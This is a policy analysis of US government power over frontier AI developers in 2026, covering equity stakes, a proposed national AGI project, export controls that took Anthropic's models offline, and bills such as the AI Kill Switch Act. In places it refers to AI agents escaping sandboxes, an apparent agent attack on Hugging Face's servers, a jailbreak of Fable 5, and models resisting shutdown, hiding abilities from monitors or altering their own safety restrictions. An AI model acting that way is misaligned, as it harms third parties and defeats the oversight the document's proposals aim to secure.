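OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. Trump took up the idea on 5 June, when he told reporters that Americans could become partners of the AI companies and that he had "spoken to all of them". His remarks surprised some of the leading companies, according to *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

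Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with the shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

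In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI laboratories but said he "might" take shares in them. He also repeated his opposition to regulation. By late November he had considered a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but had not raised it with the company, according to TASS's *Trump says US could acquire stake in Nvidia*.

Trump's plan differs from Sanders's mainly in its purpose. Trump has talked about sharing wealth and making AI more popular, whereas Sanders also wants the public to be able to "slow it down", as he put it in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The government acquired its Intel shares under a law on semiconductor subsidies, but Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a deal with AI developers would probably require an act of Congress.

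### Security, public benefit and safety

Early arguments for a state project cited national security. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, called for nationalisation in Politico in 2023, comparing AI with atomic energy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies or be trusted to control such a powerful weapon. He expected contracts and joint ventures between the government, laboratories and cloud companies rather than a formal takeover, so Trump's refusal to nationalise the companies does not refute the forecast. Its deadline has also not yet passed.

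*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) also describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control. The comparison is limited because few businesses need enriched uranium, whereas millions of people use frontier models for ordinary work. A state that took over the laboratories would have to run a very large commercial service or shut it down.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail in the financial markets, and preserve what is useful. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal and doubt that frontier AI can make lasting profits, because models lose their value within months and cheaper rivals are close behind. Under their plan, national laboratories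 would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run them, much as public bodies supply water. Congress would oversee the research, and the laboratories would limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public.

Their condition, a crash, now looks further from being met than it did in August. Anthropic went public in November and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, Associated Press, November 2026). But some of their reasons for public AI do not depend on a crash. A public laboratory could publish its methods, use only licensed training data and refuse advertising while private companies carried on. The state would also gain engineers who understand frontier models, whom regulators often lack. The laboratory could not slow other developers down, though, and if it tried to match the leading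 models, it would become another competitor in the race.

The safety argument is for a single project, since developers cut corners partly because they fear losing ground to one another. If one organisation did all of a country's frontier work, it could pause for three months without losing customers to a domestic rival. It could also pool safety researchers and protect one set of model weights instead of several, and none of these benefits depend on the project making a profit.

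### How a single project might be run

Much would depend on the project's rules, beginning with the powers of its board. The board could require its consent before the project started a large training run, let agents inside the project use a new model, or released the model to anyone outside. It could also require fewer votes to stop than to continue. On a board of ten, for example, a new training run might need seven votes and a pause three.

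A pause protocol would list in advance the events that automatically stop work, such as agents leaving their sandboxes, a failure of monitoring, or a model doing more than a set share of the research on its successor. Work would resume only after the board voted to allow it. Under such a protocol, the OpenAI staff who let testing continue after the alert in June would have had to stop and then persuade someone else that it was safe to go on. But staff who wanted to meet a deadline could still weaken the rule by classifying serious alerts as minor.

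The government could also give the project first claim on chips. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to do this. If factories produced 10 million advanced AI chips a year and the project took 6 million, private companies would have to share the remaining 4 million. They might still build useful products but would find it hard to overtake the project. The project could reserve some of its chips for safety research so that the teams building new models did not use them all.

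An allied project would share these powers among several countries. The United States has reason to include allies because Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines those factories need. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought have suggested modelling an international AGI project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964. Intelsat members voted in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States a majority. A similar voting system would make American participation more likely, but allies could do little to stop a reckless American decision unless some votes required more than a simple majority.

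### Whether ownership reduces the danger

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% government stake in a $3 trillion AI company would be worth $60 billion and notes that this would give the government a financial incentive to help such companies grow. If a year's delay cut the company's value by a tenth, a government with a 2% stake would lose $6 billion, one with half the company would lose $150 billion, and one with only a golden share would lose nothing.

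In theory, a public owner should be more careful than a private one, because a government answers to the people a catastrophe would harm. But profits from the shares would reach the budget every year, whereas a catastrophe might never happen or might happen under a later president. Under Sanders's bill, every household would also face this conflict between income and safety. If a slowdown reduced the fund's value by 30%, a payment of $1,000 would fall to $700. The commissioners could legally accept that loss for the sake of safety, but Congress decides how the money is spent, and its members would hear from angry voters.

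Ownership of several rival companies could solve their prisoner's dilemma, since a shareholder with half of every developer could tell all of them to wait 90 days. But Sanders's bill forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of companies in the same market, and a shared slowdown might well break that rule. The clause protects consumers from a government-run cartel, but it also removes one of the main safety benefits of common ownership. Congress could add an exception for slowdowns ordered by a safety agency, though an agency with that power would not need the shares to slow development.

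Board seats are also a slow way to prevent accidents. A government director at OpenAI would probably have learned of the June alert too late. A monitoring rule or an embedded evaluator would have been more likely to catch the problem, and neither requires state ownership.

A single project would give the government far more control, but it might speed up AI development. If three companies with equal numbers of chips merged, the project could train a model with three times the computing power any of them had before. Other countries might see the project as preparation for military dominance and start their own. A merger would end the race between American companies but could worsen the race between the United States and China, unless China joined or both countries agreed to limits.

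A single project would also have fewer outsiders looking for mistakes. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the July attack and first made it public. A secret state project could classify a similar incident. Independent inspectors could reduce this danger if they reported to someone other than the project's managers.

### Objections from free-market critics

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer calls full state ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He rejects both, arguing that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, whereas competition lets many people try different ideas. He suggests that governments could instead use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

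A supporter of state stakes could answer that a passive 5% holding leaves technical decisions with the company, as it does at Intel. Thierer's argument is stronger against a single project, which might commit the country to one method of building AI and miss a safer one. But for people who want frontier development to slow down, less innovation is part of the purpose. Thierer's preference for general rules is also compatible with many of the approval and pacing proposals, as long as the rules do not favour particular companies.

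Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the government could not remain a neutral regulator of companies it partly owned. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes him as saying that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them. If a regulator fined a half-owned company $1 billion, the public fund would bear about half the cost through its shares. An independent commission would keep the shareholding separate from the regulator, but the president appoints both the commissioners and the heads of most regulators. The government already has experience with this conflict, since Cato counted about 20 companies in which the Trump administration held stakes.

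DeHaven adds that Alaska and Norway built their wealth funds from oil revenue that already belonged to the state, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sanders's reply that AI companies took the creative work of millions of people without permission or payment. This is a reason to compensate those people, but it doesn't explain why the right amount is half of each company. Many of the writers and programmers were not American and would receive nothing from the fund.

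The American Action Forum predicts that government directors would pursue political goals and that companies would compete to please the White House instead of customers. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) replies that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. Public ownership could give citizens a say in decisions that a few executives now make. How much of a say would depend on whether the commissioners followed public opinion or the politicians who nominated them.

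Critics also suspect that state ownership would be a disguised bailout. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders's bill would require no payment for the shares and would forbid the fund to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still vote to rescue one with other money, and might be more willing to do so if millions of voters received payments from the company's shares.

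### The concentration of power

David Sacks fears that nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. Ma quotes his warning that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, watch Americans and make access to benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks was arguing against Sanders's bill, which would leave several companies in place and private shareholders with half the votes, but his argument applies much more strongly to a single project.

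A leader who wants to abuse power today needs the cooperation of many officials, soldiers, police officers and engineers, and some of them may refuse. A government with sufficiently capable AI agents could use them to do much of these people's work. If it also controlled the only frontier project, no rival company would have a comparable model to detect hidden instructions or help the government's opponents. The people in charge of the project would then be very hard to remove, however they had come to power.

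Private ownership does not eliminate this danger, because a company with the only superintelligent system could threaten a government too. Several competing companies can check one another, but they also have more reason to race. A single project therefore reduces the risk that competition will produce an uncontrolled AI, but makes a controlled one more dangerous. Which risk is greater depends partly on how likely alignment is to succeed. If it will probably succeed, the most important question is who gives the AI its orders.

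The project could help guard against abuse by requiring several people from different institutions to approve any change to a model's instructions, keeping a record that courts and legislators could inspect, and giving Congress its own access to the models. If allied countries ran the project jointly, a foreign government could refuse to approve an abuse that an American official was too frightened to oppose.

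Governments have sometimes given back industries they took over. Gioino recounts that President Wilson put the American telephone network under the Post Office in June 1918 and returned it to private companies in July 1919. Controlling the telephones, however, did not make the government harder to vote out. A law creating a state AI project could set an end date, but if the project succeeded, the people bound by that date would control the most powerful technology in the country.

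## Powers the United States used on AI developers in 2026

President Trump ruled out nationalising AI companies and opposed licensing them. But in 2026 his administration barred one developer from military work, forced that developer to take its two most advanced models offline for 18 days, and helped decide which customers could use new models first. It relied mostly on laws written for procurement and exports, and on requests that developers had reason to take seriously.

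### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

At the start of 2026 Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer with models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and on 3 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

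Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which did not describe a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Lin also found that the government had punished a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports her remark that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with a company it supposedly feared would commit sabotage.

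On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Anthropic has challenged the ruling. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep its restrictions.

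Anthropic could still build any model and sell it to other customers, so the designation was not state-level intervention in the strict sense. It also penalised a developer for keeping limits on its models, whereas supporters of intervention usually want the state to impose such limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the appeals ruling could extend to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. A developer that trained its model to refuse all hacking requests might be designated a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon wanted to use it for hacking.

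### The executive order of 2 June

Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws made the administration more interested in controlling releases. In the spring, the administration asked Anthropic to hold back wider access to Mythos. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) cites a New York Times report from early May that the White House was considering having several agencies review models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on a voluntary basis since 2024.

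The White House planned a signing ceremony for an executive order on 21 May but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness. Trump privately signed a revised version on 2 June that cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The 30 days come before a developer shares such a model with "trusted partners", so ordinary customers could wait considerably longer. The developer may choose these partners together with officials.

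### How an export control shut down a domestic service

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needed a licence for particular exports.

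American export law can apply to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil may legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, giving controlled source code to a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa could count as an export to Canada.

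The Commerce Department applied this idea to anyone who typed a question into the models. Foreign users everywhere needed a licence, as did Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. A company that already verified its users' nationality could have continued to serve Americans.

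The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A pending bill would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but its letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

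Commerce could argue that access to a model transfers some of its technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software, from which engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code. The regulations still do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) nevertheless considered the government's legal authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

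### The disputed weakness and the terms of release

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) says that the government's letter contained no specific details. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

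Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), a fuller account, added that the report came from Amazon researchers and that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If this is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. Anthropic had an interest in calling the weakness minor, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

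Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

The government had a better argument than the Amazon findings alone. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from the hacking ability of Mythos 5, so even a harmless bypass could be a sign that a more serious one existed. Anthropic expects people to eventually find "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, for every developer's safeguards, including its own. But it argues that the government's standard, applied consistently, would stop nearly all new releases.

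On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public model, Fable 5, but returned first, which makes sense if the aim was to give defenders a head start. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for government research. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests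 more often.

Amodei had already asked for some of these measures to be made law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that, two days before the order, he called for mandatory outside testing. A law would have applied to his competitors too, but these promises covered only Anthropic, which made them while its main product was off the market.

### GPT-5.6, the August framework and the cryptography request

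OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote on X that he disliked "the government picking the customers", the broadcaster CNA reports.

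In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order required. Officials discussed it with AI companies at the White House, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The administration did not publish the framework, so customers, foreign governments and developers outside the discussions had no public text to consult.

The NSA's reported request in December went further because it concerned research rather than release. According to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026), the agency had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with it. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December, but they had restricted access to their findings. The cryptographer Shafi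 Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### Whether these steps amount to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It says the government decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access, and punishes companies that refuse. The table shows what legal force each step had.

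| Step | Basis | Could the developer legally refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, March | Two procurement laws | No, but it could sell to other customers |
| Review before release, June order and August framework | Voluntary agreement | Yes |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export law | No, unless a court overturned the order |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June | Government request | Yes |
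| Pause in cryptography research, December | Reported government request | Yes |

The evidence that the government influenced early access is strong. Officials approved the organisations that got Mythos 5 back, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners it had disclosed to them. The government also affected public access, for 18 days with Fable 5 and about 12 days with GPT-5.6. Two cases in one month do not establish a permanent system, but ARI's complaint in August that the administration regularly prevented releases suggests they were not isolated.

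The best evidence that refusal has consequences came from Kessler, who told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they bypass the process set out in the June order. Kessler controls exports, so he was describing export law as a possible sanction for declining a voluntary review. The events of June fit this reading, since the order came after Anthropic had refused to pause, but they do not prove it, because officials had also learned of the Amazon report.

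The claim about standards has the least support. The NSA's classified tests determine which models the framework covers, but the government has published no score or safeguard that would qualify a model for approval. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what to submit, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. In the summer of 2026, developers needed the government's consent in practice but had none of these protections, so the term "licensing" overstates how orderly the arrangement was.

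Commerce could impose export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the June order without violating it, although the think tank also sees a stark contradiction between the controls and the order's clause against mandatory licensing. That clause limits only the section that creates the voluntary framework, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Still, a reader of the licensing clause would hardly have expected the controls.

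### State capacity and arbitrary power

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline worldwide within hours, but deciding when to do so was much harder. Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others, yet the department issued its order three days after the launch. Either the testers had missed something serious, or the officials behind the order applied a different standard.

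The order also did not go through the usual checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require their approval. In a review, technical staff from several agencies might quickly have established whether older models could do the same things.

The shutdown also took a tool away from people who repair software. The R Street Institute cites a security researcher who had read the findings and thought the questions put to Fable 5 were what "normal defenders would ask". CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concludes that the order ended up hurting cyber defenders. Attackers could still use any other models they had.

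Rozenshtein's main criticism, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. This rule-of-law objection would apply even if the June order had been wise. Anthropic could not have known the standard in advance or answered the evidence before the order took effect. The public learned what was in the letter only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

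A politician could also benefit from officials' power to decide in secret which customers an AI developer may serve. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples in which officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Judge Lin had found that the Pentagon retaliated against the same company whose models Commerce restricted. Her finding does not show that the export order was also retaliation, and Commerce's decision to lift it within three weeks counts against that. The suspicion would have been easier to test if Commerce had published its reasons.

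Loesel warns that such powers tend to grow, citing China. Chinese regulators began in 2022 by requiring platforms to register their algorithms, added security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. American developers have better legal protection because they can sue the government and win, as Anthropic did in California. But that victory took more than five months, and even a few weeks' delay matters when models go out of date so fast.

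Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and an emergency may leave no time for a hearing. But neither explains why the government could not publish the general standard or give Anthropic the technical evidence in confidence. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

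### Effects on allied countries

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. It argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence but is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that Washington meant to cut Europe off. It thinks foreigners were most likely affected because of how the only immediately available legal tool worked, and it notes that Americans lost the models too.

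That answers the charge of hostility well, but the dependence remains. Nationality also mattered when access returned. Commerce approved American organisations first, and Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners at the end of June.

Woodward and Rogoyski think very few countries can train their own frontier models. They recommend that the others negotiate guarantees of access, build the capacity to run models themselves and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so another sudden withdrawal would give American allies a reason to adopt models that Washington has much less control over.

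### Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would replace these ad hoc measures with a set procedure. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu 2026) calls the June order a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

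The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that sell access to a model and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Training the model must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold would rise as prices fell. If a chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 FLOP. At $1 an hour, $100 million would buy twice as much, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered unless officials updated the definition, which the bill requires them to do each year.

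Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access and suspend individual accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graduated response: slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, or shutting it down. Hospitals or power companies that depended on the model could switch to an earlier version or a backup system.

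The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Such an incident occurs if a model does any of the following outside structured testing:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
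- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

The response would have to be proportionate. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident, the decision and the measures ordered.

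A company would have 48 hours after the Secretary issued an order to ask for reconsideration, and 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. If the Secretary did not answer a reconsideration request within five days, it would count as refused. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

This procedure gives a company more certainty than Anthropic had in June, but it might not apply to the events that prompted it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to the Fable 5 shutdown and the Hugging Face attack. A jailbreak alone is not a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have used the emergency power against Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic describes.

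The Hugging Face case is less clear. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in structured testing, and the government could reply that the protection for testing ended when the agents reached another company's servers. The bill also covers companies that offer a model to others, and the model behind most of the attack was unreleased. Lieu acknowledges that the bill does not cover open-weight models.

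In other respects the emergency power is very broad. An agent that pursued an unintended goal without hurting anyone could meet the definition of an incident, so the limits of the power would depend largely on how officials and judges interpreted "proportionate". A stricter definition would require serious harm or credible evidence that it was imminent. This would exclude trivial failures but still let the government act before anyone died.

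The bill would also not change Commerce's export powers, so the department could send another letter like the one in June. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only lawful one, as the FRONTIER Act would do with its own procedure.

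## How governments, legislators and the public responded

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the United States. Governments elsewhere mostly issued statements. About two-thirds of Americans told pollsters they wanted more regulation of AI.

### Trump's reply and the White House Accord

President Trump replied on 14 September, two days after the essay appeared. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) notes that it was unclear which powers he meant. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies that beg for regulation and called their request "a bit of a Trojan horse".

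Trump's claim is partly right. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the executive can take a product off the market within hours, and criminal law already prohibits hacking. But neither gives officials a routine way to check a dangerous test before it starts, and such a check might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who attended but did not sign, so the Accord leaves out at least one large company that trains its own models.

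Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
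- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The Accord meets the first of the three conditions for state intervention because it governs how companies build and release advanced AI. It covers training, which a check at release would miss. It fails the other two conditions. No public body can compel a signatory to comply, and NDTV Profit (2026) reports that the text contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

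If OpenAI's agents broke into another company, OpenAI would have failed to keep its promise, but the Accord would not require it even to tell the government. The reports go to the company's own board. A signatory that falsely told customers it had carried out the audits might face some legal risk, but that risk comes from older consumer-protection statutes that punish deception.

Those present disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to the Accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did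 not name any members or explain what powers it would have.

Trump signed one legally binding document that day, an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Business Standard reports that the order also called for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. It binds federal agencies but places no requirements on developers.

### Bills in Congress

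The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes more than a dozen proposals. The table shows those most directly related to advanced AI.

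| Proposal | Main supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (reporting, audits and emergency suspension) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) and 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Trahan is rewriting it; Obernolte has not agreed to the changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (emergency shutdown) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Not passed; Lieu plans to pursue it in the new Congress |
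| AI Agent Accountability Act (a right to sue over hacking by AI agents) | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Murphy (Democrat) | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar and Khanna (Democrats) | Introduced in both chambers |
| Human Control Over AI Act (no models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist) | Khanna (Democrat) | Planned |
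| Tighter limits on chip exports to China | Party leaders on both sides of the House | Under negotiation for the annual defence bill |

Republicans and Democrats have sponsored bills together on audits, incident reports, liability and emergency powers. The main sponsors of the outright bans are all on the left. The bans have some allies on the right outside Congress. Steve Bannon and Sanders both planned to attend the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering in Washington on 15 September, along with legislators from both parties. But the left and right can agree that AI should serve people much more easily than they can agree to ban a class of AI systems.

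Trahan's rewrite would move the FRONTIER Act closer to what Amodei and the safety campaigners want. It would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement and expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Because of the changes, Trahan may lose her Republican partner, who helped make the bill one of the more likely to pass.

A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, led by two Democrats and a Republican, has more than two dozen members. They intend to draft bills. After an AI system malfunctions, they also intend to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. A caucus cannot compel a company to answer questions, so the members would depend on developers' goodwill or on a committee with subpoena power.

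The proposal most likely to pass quickly would mainly restrict China. One version, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers or giving them remote access to those chips. Both the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding some chip restrictions to the defence bill. On 16 November, the Commerce Department had already issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. American officials were using binding law that autumn to slow foreign developers, while leaving the pace of American ones to a voluntary pledge.

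### China, the United Nations and Europe

China's Foreign Ministry objected to Amodei's wish to keep restricting Chinese access to advanced AI technology. It said AI development should emphasise cooperation over confrontation and rejected attempts to hold back Chinese technology. According to Asianet Newsable, the state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality and argued that restricting China would make AI harder to govern globally.

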